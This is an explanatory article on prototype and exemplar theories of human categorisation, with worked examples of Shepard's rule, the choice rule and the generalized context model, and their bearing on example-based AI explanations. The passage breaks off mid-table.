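# Prototype and exemplar theories of human categorisation and their use in designing AI explanations

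## Categories, typicality and similarity

Prototype theory and exemplar theory are accounts from cognitive psychology of how people sort things into categories. According to prototype theory, someone who sees an unfamiliar bird compares it with a summary of birds built up over the years, something like an average bird. According to exemplar theory, she compares it with particular birds she remembers. Psychologists have tested the two theories against each other for about half a century, mostly with artificial categories and mathematical models. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed both ideas for systems that explain an output by showing people examples.

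A category is a set of things that people treat as the same for some purpose, such as birds, granite or chairs. In the handbook chapter *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho use "category" for the things and "concept" for the idea of them in someone's head. This distinction matters because prototype and exemplar theories disagree only about what is in the head.

According to Lupyan's *Categorization* (2026), people categorise in order to generalise and infer. No two mushrooms are exactly alike, so a person can apply what she learnt from one to the next only if she treats them as relevantly similar. Once she categorises an object as an apple, she can also infer properties she cannot yet see, such as how it will taste and that it will bruise if dropped. A rough judgement is often enough, since a fruit that looks enough like an apple is probably edible whatever its name,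 but a driver approaching a road sign must decide whether it is a stop sign. A category is more useful the more its membership predicts, which is presumably why nobody has a category made up of llamas, peaches and Ringo Starr (an example from Goldstone and colleagues).

### The classical view and graded membership

On the classical view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, every category has a definition made up of conditions that are each necessary (every member meets them) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all is a member). The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), much of the view's appeal is that a single definition explains how people learn a concept, how they categorise things and what the word refers to. People learn the concept by assembling the conditions and categorise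 things by checking them against those conditions, and the word refers to whatever meets them all. Early experimenters assumed this view. In 1956 Bruner and colleagues gave people cards that varied in shape, colour, number of figures and border, and had them work out the rule that defined a category, such as "all red triangles".

Definitions turned out to be hard to find for categories outside the laboratory. Wittgenstein asked what baseball, Frisbee and roulette have in common that wars and debates lack. Fun, rules, and winners and losers all fail as answers, because each includes something that is not a game or excludes something that is. Even defining "bachelor" as an unmarried man fails, since it would include the Pope. Definitions may still exist that nobody has managed to write down, but people's own judgements were stronger evidence against the view that categories have them.

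In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked thirty college students, in two separate sessions, to decide for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit whether the first item belonged to the second. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and many changed their answers between sessions. If categories have definitions, the disagreement could mean that each student had a different definition of furniture. The changed answers are harder to explain this way, because a student's own definition would have to change between sessions.

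Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. Lupyan notes that most people find robins more birdlike than penguins, although both meet any definition of "bird" equally well. Rosch and Mervis (1975) reported that people rate typicality reliably and that the ratings predict performance in other tasks. People are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, and they generalise more readily from it. For example, they are more willing to conclude that all birds have more potassium in their blood than humans do when told that robins do than when told that penguins do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical view is consistent with these results but does not explain them.

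That conclusion is more cautious than the one many psychologists drew, because differences in typicality do not by themselves imply degrees of membership. For example, people may consider a penguin a poor example of a bird without doubting that it is one.

People misjudge membership even in categories with undisputed definitions, such as triangles. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Lupyan found that educated adults often say that scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, are not triangles, and that some class 798 as odd. They made these errors with and without time pressure, even when they could state the rule in full. A sizeable minority held that 400 is more even than 798. *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013) describes another of Lupyan's tests, about a contest open only to grandmothers, each with the same chance of winning. People tended to think a 68-year-old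 with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

People make graded judgements even about "triangle", which has a definition, so graded judgements cannot show that "bird" lacks one. But people who know a category's definition still sort partly by resemblance, and sometimes make mistakes because of it. Prototype and exemplar theory are theories of how people sort, so this second point is the one that matters for them. They can be right even though resemblance does not settle every case. Most people, including children, think a dog is still a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. Both theories are best supported for quick judgements based on appearance.

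### Feature space

To determine how far resemblance guides a judgement, psychologists measure it using a feature space, in which each item is a point and similar items lie close together. Experimenters know the dimensions of this space in advance when they draw shapes that vary only in, say, size and angle. They do not know in advance which dimensions people use to distinguish rocks or animals, so they usually infer them with multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that constructs the space from similarity judgements.

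To build a similarity map, researchers ask people to rate how alike the items in each pair are. The ratings fill a table with one row and one column for every item. An algorithm then places the items as points and adjusts their positions until the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible, with similar items close together. The number of dimensions the map needs depends on the ratings. If people rate A as similar to B and B as similar to C, but A as much less similar to C, the three points can lie on a line. If they rate all three pairs as equally similar, the points must form an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions.

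In *Toward the development of a feature-space representation for a complex natural category*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2017) mapped the perceived similarity of rocks. They chose one picture for each of 30 types, such as granite, obsidian and slate, and 82 students rated all 435 possible pairs from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). The students were not told which features to consider. A map with two dimensions accounted for 71.3% of the variance in the average ratings, one with three for 83.5%, and one with eight for 96.6%. Rotating such a map leaves every distance unchanged, so its axes have no inherent meaning. The researchers therefore rotated it to line up with other people's direct ratings of the rocks. Six axes then matched easily named properties, with correlations including .97 for lightness of colour, .89 for shininess, .87 for average grain size and .75 for smoothness.

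The number of pairs to rate grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so the 360 pictures in the full rock collection would make 64,620 pairs. A map of general resemblance also contains only what the raters happened to notice, and Nosofsky and colleagues warn that it may leave out a dimension that is crucial for telling two similar rocks apart.

A more basic objection, which Tversky raised in 1977, is that people's judgements of similarity violate the axioms of distance, such as symmetry (A is as far from B as B is from A). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recalls this objection while proposing the same method for AI models, whose ratings of, for instance, pairs of colours can be collected by prompting. Similarity judgements also depend on context. People find grey more like white than black when judging hair, but more like black than white when judging clouds,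 whereas a fixed map has only one position for grey.

### From distance to choice

Part of the answer to the problem of context is to let attention stretch the map. If xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m, the distance between items i and j is

d(i, j) = (Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ)¹ᐟʳ

The wₘ are attention weights. They are non-negative and add up to 1, so a person who attends more to one dimension attends less to the others. A large weight stretches the space along its dimension and a small one shrinks it. The exponent r depends on the kind of dimension. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* follows the usual practice of setting r = 1 for dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and angle. The distance is then a weighted sum of the differences, known as city-block distance. For dimensions that people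 perceive as fused, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, the paper sets r = 2, which gives ordinary straight-line distance.

Weights explain only some of these effects. They can bring grey hair nearer to white hair if the map has a second dimension to stretch, such as the person's age. On a single scale from black to white, stretching cannot change which end is nearer to grey. Weights also don't make similarity asymmetric unless they change with the direction of the comparison.

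Similarity is a number that falls as distance grows, and the standard formula for it is Shepard's rule:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))

Here c is the sensitivity, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and each additional unit of distance multiplies the similarity by the same fraction, so the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

In a made-up example, rocks vary in lightness and grain size, each on a scale from 1 to 9. A new rock has lightness 4 and grain size 2, and a remembered piece of granite has lightness 5 and grain size 7. With r = 1 and equal weights, the distance between them is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. With c = 0.5, their similarity is exp(−1.5), or 0.22. If the person attends mostly to lightness, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance between the same two rocks falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and their similarity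 rises to exp(−0.7), or 0.50.

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise Shepard's derivation of the curve's shape. An animal that has found one berry good to eat can assume that the berry belongs to a region of the space in which all berries are good, without knowing the region's size, shape or location. Almost any region that contains the first berry also contains its close neighbours, but only large ones contain distant berries. Averaged over all possible regions, the chance that another berry is good therefore falls almost exponentially with its distance from the first.

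The largest test of the rule comes from Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*. They used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, and collected over 600,000 judgements. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others were told that the animal in one picture had a certain (fictitious) enzyme and judged how likely the other animal was to have it. The researchers mapped the pictures by multidimensional scaling and tested which curve best related judgement to distance. The scaling assumes that similarity falls with distance but does not assume the shape of the curve, so the test is not circular. For ratings of similarity between fruits, an exponential curve explained 57.5% of the variance and a straight line 44.1%. For the enzyme question, the exponential curve's advantage was only about two percentage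 points. A quadratic curve did almost as well as the exponential throughout.

Some data fit other curves better than the exponential. Nosofsky (1988) reports that his experiments on identifying and categorising items revealed a Gaussian relation, in which similarity stays high at short distances before it drops. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), which examined how people's descriptions of abstract tangram figures carry over from one figure to another, a quadratic curve fitted best, the exponential somewhat less well, and a straight line worst. There is good evidence that similarity falls along a curve, but the exact exponential form is better treated as a convenient approximation.

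The last step turns similarities into behaviour. Write S(A) for the total evidence that the new item belongs to category A, and S(B) for the evidence that it belongs to B. According to the choice rule, the probability that the person answers "A" is

P(A) = S(A)ᵞ / [S(A)ᵞ + S(B)ᵞ]

The exponent γ, called the response scaling, measures how consistently the person picks the favoured category. At γ = 1 she picks each category in proportion to its evidence, and as γ grows she picks the one with more evidence nearly every time. Suppose that besides the granite she remembers a piece of basalt at lightness 2 and grain size 1. With equal weights, its distance from the new rock is 1.5 and its similarity is 0.47. She therefore answers "granite" with probability 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.47), about 0.32, or 0.18 if γ is 2. If she attends mostly to lightness, as before, the similarity to the basalt falls to 0.39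 and the similarity to the granite is 0.50. With γ at 1, the probability of "granite" then rises to 0.56, so the change in attention alone makes "granite" the more likely answer.

### What a new item is compared with

The example was easy because each category had a single remembered member. If the person remembers twenty pieces of granite, some pale and some dark, she could compute S(granite) in two ways. In the prototype model, she averages the twenty into one typical granite, the prototype, and computes the new rock's similarity to that. In the generalized context model (GCM), the standard exemplar model, she computes the new rock's similarity to each of the twenty and adds up the results. Peters (2025), in the university lecture *Concepts & Categorization*, makes the same distinction between similarity to the prototypes of the candidate categories and summed similarity to all their known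 members. The two models can give different results because Shepard's curve is not a straight line. One remembered granite that nearly matches the new rock can add more to the sum than a dozen distant ones, and averaging first loses this effect.

An explanation by example justifies an AI system's output by showing data items, whereas other explanations give rules or the weights of features. A program that labels a photograph "granite" might show the most similar photographs from its training data, or one that represents granite in general. Either way, the reader has to judge one item by others, and theories of categorisation describe how people do that. Goldstone and colleagues note that computer scientists developed methods close to exemplar models, such as case-based and nearest-neighbour methods, for their practical power. They also describe a finding that doctors diagnosed skin disorders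 better when a case resembled one they had seen before, even where the resemblance lay in features they knew to be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Examples can therefore sway a reader through similarities that had no bearing on the program's answer, and the program's measure of similarity may differ from the reader's.

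## Prototype theory

The prototype in the granite example was an average. Smith and Minda (1998) say in *Prototypes in the Mist* that this version of the theory dominated early research. But psychologists have also used "prototype" for other kinds of summary, and several well-known objections to the theory are really objections to averaging.

### What psychologists mean by "prototype"

For artificial items such as patterns of dots, psychologists usually define the prototype as the mean of the category's members on each dimension of the feature space. This works less well for everyday categories. Lupyan points out that robins are very typical birds but hardly average ones. The average weight of a hummingbird, a robin and an ostrich is thirty kilograms or more.

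A prototype can also be a list of the features that members most often have. On this view, robins are typical birds because they are small, fly and sing, as many other birds do, and penguins are atypical because they lack these features. Some psychologists do not count such a list as a prototype. Flannagan et al. (1986), for example, name prototypes, feature frequencies and stored instances as three separate proposals about what people learn. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, thought that frequencies and prototypes conflicted only if one defined a prototype as a set of averages, as Reed had done in 1972. They preferred a broader definition, in which a prototype could be any abstract representation of a category, or the members that people compare other items with.

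On that last interpretation, the prototype is a real member, or kind of member, that is the clearest case of its category. For birds, it would be the robin itself.

For some categories, the best example is an ideal rather than an average member. Lupyan describes categories that people put together for a purpose, which Barsalou studied in the 1980s. People organise things not to eat on a diet around calories, and things to rescue from a burning house around value and irreplaceability. They judge each member by how much of the relevant quality it has. The best example of something not to eat on a diet is therefore presumably a food with a great many calories, while a food with an average number for the category is only a middling example.

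### The dot-pattern experiments

The classic evidence for averaging comes from Posner and Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). They started each category with one arrangement of dots, the prototype, and produced its members by moving every dot at random. In a current version of the procedure, described in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022), the experimenter places nine dots at random in the central 30 × 30 area of a 50 × 50 grid, then shifts each by a random amount within a 20 × 20 area around its starting point. Larger shifts give a more distorted member.

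Posner and Keele's participants learnt to sort the distorted patterns without seeing the prototypes. When tested, according to Lupyan, they classified the prototypes better than new distortions and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had studied. The more the studied patterns varied, the better people classified new patterns that were highly distorted, according to the original abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools.

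*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes a typical later, more elaborate version of the experiment. People learn 18 patterns in three categories, with three, six and nine members. They are then tested on the old patterns, the unseen prototypes, new patterns with moderate or extreme distortion, and random patterns. Among the patterns they have not seen, they do best on the prototypes and worst on the extreme distortions. At first, they usually do better still on the old patterns. When other participants take the test after a delay of up to several weeks, performance on the old patterns has often dropped to the level of the prototypes or below it. Prototype theorists concluded that people form the average while learning and forget it more slowly than the individual patterns.

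People may even believe that they have seen the prototype. In *Coding Systems in Perception and Cognition*, a progress report to the agency that funded the work, Posner (1968) describes an experiment by his colleague Frost. People saw a running series of dot patterns and judged each one old or new. Once they had seen several distortions of a prototype, they called the prototype "old" as often as they correctly recognised a repeated pattern. However, Frost could use only relatively few distortions, and some of the other results were unclear.

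The advantage for old patterns is compatible with a theory on which people keep only an average. Hintzman, who defends a rival account, points out that learners' prototype is the average of only the patterns they have seen, and that a sample's average is usually closer to the members of that sample than to other items from the same source. A person who kept only the average would therefore still do somewhat better on the old patterns, even though old and new distortions are equally far from the pattern that generated them.

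The experiments do not show when the averaging happens. Posner and Keele wrote that it might take place during learning or only when the prototype first appeared in the test. The experiments also do not rule out that people never average the patterns at all, because an unseen prototype resembles many remembered patterns at once. Exemplar theorists explain the result this way.

### Family resemblance

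Dot patterns have a prototype because the experimenter generates them from one. Natural categories such as furniture and fruit were not made this way, so Rosch and Mervis asked what makes some of their members more typical than others. They took their answer from Wittgenstein, who suggested that the things a word covers may be linked by a family resemblance. Items with the parts AB, BC, CD and DE have a family resemblance because each shares a part with a neighbour, though no part is common to all four.

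Rosch and Mervis chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 items from each, ranging from excellent examples (chair, for furniture) to poor ones (telephone). They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, with 20 students per item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false and filled in obvious omissions. Each attribute then scored one point for every item in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores.

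This sum predicted typicality closely. Its rank correlation with earlier typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Familiarity explains typicality less well. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of someone who sees both rugs and tables every day, yet finds tables much more typical furniture.

Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 items shared, and two had none. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis used this to explain why people who hear about the experiment insist that all members of a category must have a lot in common. These people are probably thinking of the most typical members.

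Typical members also share fewer attributes with neighbouring categories. For pictures of chairs, the correlation between typicality and the number of attributes shared with sofas, stools or cushions was −0.67. For cars, the correlation between typicality and the number of attributes shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles was −0.86.

Correlations in natural categories cannot show that resemblance causes typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, though they scrambled the letters within each string before showing it. The middle two strings share the most letters with the rest. Students who learnt categories with this structure made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the outermost two. After practice, they still identified the middle strings faster (560 milliseconds against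 692) and ranked them as more typical. These differences disappeared when every string overlapped equally with the others in its category. They returned when some strings shared more letters than others with the opposing category. Students then made an average of 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most.

The experiments are good evidence that overlap with other members makes an item typical, but not that people store a summary of the category. JXPHM has a family resemblance score of 15. Adding up how many strings contain each of its letters gives this score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), and so does adding up how many letters it shares with each string, itself included (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0). The first method uses a summary of the category, a table of letter frequencies, and the second uses the individual members. The two always agree, so typicality ratings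 that follow the score fit both the view that people store a summary and the view that they store individual members. Rosch and Mervis were explicit that they were describing the structure of categories and had no model of how people process them.

### The prototype model

Reed (1972), who studied how people sort schematic faces, did propose such a model. If category A has n members, its prototype a has the value

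aₘ = (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼₘ

on dimension m, where xⱼₘ is the value of member j on that dimension. Category B has a prototype b, calculated in the same way. A person who sees a new item i weighs the dimensions by how much attention she gives them, as in the distance formula above, and chooses the category whose prototype is nearer.

Reed's rule gives a definite answer for every item, but people waver. Later versions therefore turn each distance into a similarity with Shepard's rule and put the two similarities into the choice rule. The result simplifies to

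P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cγ · [d(i, b) − d(i, a)]))

The two distances affect the prediction only through their difference. The sensitivity c and the response scaling γ appear only as the product cγ, so in this model we cannot tell from a person's choices whether the person perceives differences sharply or chooses consistently. As cγ grows, the formula approaches Reed's rule.

Suppose that category A has members at 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a single dimension, and category B has members at 6, 7 and 8. The averages are 4 and 7. With c = 1 and γ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

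| Item | Distance to A's prototype | Distance to B's prototype | Probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (member of A) | 3 | 6 | 95% |
| 2 (member of A) | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| 4 (new) | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 5 (new) | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 6 (member of B) | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 7 (member of B) | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 (member of A) | 6 | 3 | 5% |
| 10.5 (new) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5% |

For item 2 the difference between the distances is 5 − 2 = 3, and 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) is 0.95. The difference is also 3 for every other item up to 4, so the model gives item 1 the same probability of belonging to A as the prototype, item 4. But the similarity of item 1 to the prototype is only exp(−3), or 0.05, against 1 for item 4. An item can therefore be a poor example of A and still be very likely to be placed in A, much as people see penguins as poor examples of birds but still call them birds.

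The model does badly at the other end of the scale. Item 10 belongs to A, but the model assigns it to B 95% of the time. It does no better on item 10.5, which lies half a unit from a known member of A and 2.5 units from the nearest member of B. The outlier at 10 raises A's average from 2 to 4, but that is still too low for the model to assign items near 10 to A.

### What an average leaves out

A prototype that is an average does not show how much a category's members vary. Members at 1, 2, 3 and 10 have the same prototype as four members that are all at 4. People do learn about spread, however. Posner's progress report also describes work by Keele, Fentress and Posner in which people who had trained on highly variable categories accepted more new patterns as members, whether or not the patterns belonged. The researchers concluded that people learn a category's boundaries as well as its central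 pattern.

A prototype theorist can accept this and add a measure of spread to the summary, for instance by giving each category its own sensitivity. If similarity to A's prototype falls off half as fast as before (c = 0.5) and B keeps c = 1, the probability that item 10.5 is an A rises from 5% to 56%. But the probability that item 6, a member of B, is classified as an A also rises, from 27% to 50%. Lowering a category's sensitivity widens it in both directions, even if its members lie on only one side.

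Averaging also discards information about which features occur together. Suppose that most spoons are metal, that the metal ones are small and that the wooden ones are large. A prototype that records each feature separately makes a large metal spoon a better example than a large wooden one, because metal is more common. One reply is that a combination such as "large and wooden" could be a single feature of the prototype. Rosch and Mervis, who worked with lists of separate attributes, conceded that such attributes might be an "analytic myth", since context may change how people perceive a feature. Lupyan cites evidence that people who learn categories defined by particular combinations of line segments come to see each combination as one unit. But ten yes-or-no features already make 45 pairs, and the theory alone does not predict which pairs people will join.

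Another reply is that people split such a category into kinds, each with its own summary. Jung and Hummel (2015), in *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle*, found some support for this with drawings of imaginary bugs. They defined two species by relations between body parts, such as a head wider than the body. Each bug had three of the four relations typical of its species, and no relation held for every member. In earlier studies, only about half the participants learnt categories like these. Dividing each species into subspecies whose members shared two relations helped people learn the species, provided they learnt the subspecies first and could see several members side by side. The results also show a limit of the theory, since people readily learn family-resemblance categories defined by features but have great difficulty with ones defined by relations.

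An average also leaves out the number of members in a category. If each member of B occurred twice, none of the figures in the table would change. Yet Hintzman lists as a routine finding that people classify new patterns better after training on more members of the category. Prototype theory can explain this well, because the average of nine distorted patterns is likely to lie closer to the original arrangement than the average of three, and so closer to new distortions of it. But this does not explain why someone might favour the larger category when an item is equally close to both prototypes. Theorists have to add a separate bias towards categories with more members to account for that.

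### Separable categories

The objection that has troubled prototype theorists most concerns the kinds of categories that comparison with averages can sort at all. Code each feature of an item as 1 if the item has it and 0 if not. With city-block distance, the quantity that decides the choice becomes

d(i, b) − d(i, a) = Σₘ wₘ (bₘ − aₘ) + 2 Σₘ wₘ (aₘ − bₘ) xᵢₘ

The first sum is the same for every item. The second is a weighted sum of the item's features, in which a feature counts towards A if it is more common in A than in B. Comparing an item with the two averages therefore gives the same answer as adding up points for its separate features and checking the total against a cut-off. Psychologists call two categories linearly separable if some choice of weights and cut-off sorts every member correctly. The categories in the numerical example are not linearly separable, because no single cut-off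 puts 1, 2, 3 and 10 on one side and 6, 7 and 8 on the other.

Smith and Minda used a subtler case with six-letter nonsense words. If the prototype of category A is *gafuzi* and the prototype of B is *wysero*, the non-separable version of A contains its prototype, five words that differ from it by one letter, and one exception that has five letters from the opposing prototype. *Gafuri* and *wysezo* could then both be members of A, despite having no letters in common. Category B also contains two words with no letters in common.

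No weights can work. A word's score is the sum of the weights at the positions where it has A's letter. The two words in A are opposites, so exactly one of them has A's letter at each position, and their scores add up to the total of all the weights. The same is true of the two words in B. If both A words scored above the cut-off and both B words below it, that total would have to be both more and less than twice the cut-off, which is impossible.

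If people rely on prototypes, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn than others. Medin and Schwanenflugel tested this in 1981 and found no such advantage. Smith and Minda reply that the experiments in this literature favoured memorisation because they typically used about four items per category, gave the categories little internal coherence, and repeated the items until people had learnt them. Participants could therefore learn a label for each item without any sense of a category. Medin and Schwanenflugel had already recognised that small categories may call for special strategies.

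This reasonably explains why the advantage failed to appear, but a single average per category cannot explain how people eventually learn small non-separable categories, including the exceptions. Someone who had only those averages would keep misclassifying the exceptions however long she practised. Smith and Minda accept that people rely on memorised members by that stage, and defend the prototype as an account of how people start learning categories, especially larger and more coherent ones.

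## Exemplar theory

Smith and Minda accept that people come to rely on memorised members of a category late in learning. Exemplar theorists think people always classify this way, without consulting a summary of the category. On their account, people classify even an ordinary robin as a bird because it resembles birds they remember.

An exemplar is an individual category member stored in memory. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, write that theorists usually understand exemplars as detailed copies of the items a person has seen. The copies leave out whatever she did not attend to, and usually the circumstances, such as the room she was in. A second encounter with the same item may add another exemplar or strengthen the existing one. The two are equivalent in the models below.

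### The context model

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, turned this idea into a model with numerical predictions. They accepted that people have general knowledge about categories but proposed that people do not use it to classify. Instead, a new item brings to mind similar items the person remembers, along with the category stored with each.

The context model takes its name from the idea that each feature of an item is part of the context for its other features. Someone who has learnt that a blue circle belongs in category A stores the colour, shape and label together, and needs both the colour and the shape to recall the label. A red circle is therefore a poor cue, even though its shape matches.

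In the model, each feature m has a number sₘ between 0 and 1, which is the similarity of two items that differ on that feature. Items that match on a feature have a similarity of 1 there. The overall similarity is the product:

s(i, j) = Πₘ sₘ, taken over the features on which i and j differ

If the number for colour is 0.5 and the number for shape is 0.2, a yellow circle and a blue triangle have a similarity of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The number for colour would be higher for yellow and orange than for yellow and blue. The probability of answering "A" is the item's summed similarity to the remembered members of A divided by its summed similarity to all remembered items, which is the choice rule with γ = 1.

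Because the model multiplies feature similarities, one difference can outweigh any number of matches. A mannequin resembles a person in size, shape and clothing, but people don't classify it as one. If they added up the evidence, these matches would outweigh the fact that it is not alive. When the values are multiplied, a value near 0 for that one feature brings the overall similarity close to 0. A feature can therefore be almost necessary for membership even though the model gives the category no definition.

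Multiplying also gives close neighbours extra influence. If every sₘ is 0.3, an item that differs from one remembered member on one feature and from another on three has a summed similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. An item that differs from each member on two features has a summed similarity of only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the average number of differences is the same.

Medin and Schaffer illustrate the model with six items that have four yes-or-no features. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. No weighted sum of the features can sort all six correctly. Changing the third feature from 0 to 1 turns 0001, an A, into 0011, a B, but it also turns 1100, a B, into 1110, an A, so the feature's weight would have to be both positive and negative. With every sₘ at 0.3, the context model still classifies each item correctly with a probability between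 62% and 88%.

The items 1111 and 0000 combine the most common features of their categories, so a prototype model with equal weights predicts that they are equally easy to classify. The context model predicts 88% correct classification for 1111 and 78% for 0000, because the nearest neighbour of 1111 (1110) is in the same category and that of 0000 (0001) is in the other. Medin and Schaffer designed their experiments around differences of this kind. One of them, with five items in one category and four in the other, has been repeated many times.

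### The generalized context model

Nosofsky's generalized context model (GCM), published in 1986, extends the context model to items that differ by degree. It takes the distance formula with attention weights and Shepard's rule, both described above, and applies them to every remembered member. With city-block distance, the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

exp(−c Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|) = Πₘ exp(−c wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|)

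For yes-or-no features, each factor is 1 if the items match and exp(−c wₘ) if they differ, so the context model is a special case with sₘ = exp(−c wₘ). With four equally weighted features and c = 4.8, every sₘ is 0.3. If the person then gives colour a weight of 0.7 and each other feature 0.1, sₘ falls to 0.03 for colour and rises to 0.62 for the others. A colour mismatch now nearly rules a category out, and other mismatches matter less than before.

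The full model is

S(A) = Σⱼ Vⱼ s(i, j), summed over the remembered members j of A

P(A) = b(A) S(A)ᵞ / [b(A) S(A)ᵞ + b(B) S(B)ᵞ]

The memory strength Vⱼ gives some exemplars more weight than others. Researchers seldom estimate it from the data and usually set it to how often the learner saw item j with that category's label. It cancels out if she saw every item equally often. The biases b(A) and b(B) represent a preference for one answer regardless of the item. Only their ratio matters, so they cancel out if she has no preference.

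In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky derived a single map of 16 items from the mistakes people made when identifying them one by one, and used it to predict how people would sort the same items in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate provided the attention weights wₘ could change from task to task. This is good evidence that attention alters similarity, since the map came from the identification task.

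The sensitivity c determines how many members influence the answer. At c = 0, every similarity is 1 and the answer depends only on how many members each category has. As c grows, distant members contribute less, until the nearest one determines the answer. The response scaling γ is applied to the finished sums, so unlike c, it does not change each member's share of a sum. The two parameters therefore have different effects in the GCM, which is not the case in the prototype model. Ashby and Maddox added γ in 1993, and psychologists have disputed whether it belongs in the model.

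### The same numbers with remembered members

This example uses the categories from the previous section, with members of A at 1, 2, 3 and 10 and members of B at 6, 7 and 8. As before, c and γ are both 1. Memory strengths are equal and there is no bias.

| Item | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | "A" in the GCM | "A" in the prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (member of A) | 1.50 | 0.01 | 99% | 95% |
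| 2 (member of A) | 1.74 | 0.03 | 98% | 95% |
| 4 (new) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 (new) | 0.21 | 0.55 | 28% | 73% |
| 6 (member of B) | 0.09 | 1.50 | 6% | 27% |
| 7 (member of B) | 0.08 | 1.74 | 4% | 5% |
| 10 (member of A) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 83% | 5% |
| 10.5 (new) | 0.61 | 0.12 | 83% | 5% |

For item 2, the person's memory of the item itself contributes exp(0) = 1, its neighbours at 1 and 3 contribute 0.37 each, and the member at 10 contributes almost nothing. The two models agree on this item but disagree about item 10.5. For that item, the member of A at 10 is half a unit away and contributes 0.607, while the members of A at 1, 2 and 3 together add less than 0.001. The members of B at 8, 7 and 6 contribute 0.082, 0.030 and 0.011. The disagreement comes entirely from the remembered exception at 10, without which the probability of "A" would fall below 1%.

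In the GCM, the exception at 10 affects only nearby items, whereas in the prototype model it shifted A's average for every item. The models also differ on item 5. It is closer to A's average of 4 than to B's average of 7, but its nearest neighbour is the B at 6, and the nearest A, at 3, is twice as far away. The GCM gives item 4, A's average, only a 73% probability of belonging to A, because A has no member at 4.

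The lower the sensitivity c, the more distant members count. At c = 3 the probability that item 10.5 is an A rises above 99%. At c = 0.3 it falls to 50%, because the item's summed similarity to the three members of B is 1.08, almost as much as the 1.10 for A's four members. The probability also depends on how often the learner has seen each member. If the learner had seen each member of B twice as often, the probability at c = 1 would be 71% instead of 83%, whereas the prototype model's figure would stay the same.

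Item 50 also has an 83% chance of going to A, because moving right from 10 shrinks every similarity by the same factor and the choice rule compares only the two totals. A person would presumably notice that 50 is unlike anything she has seen. The GCM can represent this with the total similarity to all remembered items, which is practically zero at 50. Nosofsky uses this total to predict whether people judge an item old or new, so the same exemplars are used for both categorisation and recognition. He reports that the total fits many recognition judgements by people who had learnt categories.

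### How an unseen prototype can come out ahead

An exemplar theorist explains people's good performance on the unseen prototypes in Posner and Keele's kind of experiment by adding up similarities. Suppose that a category has members at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and that nobody has seen the centre, 3. At c = 1 the summed similarities are

centre, 3: 2 exp(−1) + 2 exp(−2) = 1.01

old item, 1: 1 + exp(−1) + exp(−3) + exp(−4) = 1.44

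The old item has the advantage of matching itself exactly. But at c = 0.3, similarity falls so slowly with distance that being fairly close to all four members counts for more than matching one and being far from two others. The centre therefore has a higher summed similarity (2.58) than the old item (2.45), even though the calculation uses no average.

The centre does not overtake every old item. The member at 2 still has a summed similarity of 2.70 at c = 0.3, because on a single dimension it is nearly as central as 3. The prototype can stand out much more in dot patterns. Nine dots have 18 coordinates, so random distortions mostly move away from the prototype in different directions, and each is further from the others than from the prototype. As an idealised case, take nine studied distortions, each at distance 1 from the prototype and 1.41 (the square root of 2) from one another. A new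 distortion is also at distance 1 from the prototype and 1.41 from each studied one.

| Pattern | Summed similarity at c = 2 | Summed similarity at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied distortion | 1.47 | 2.94 |
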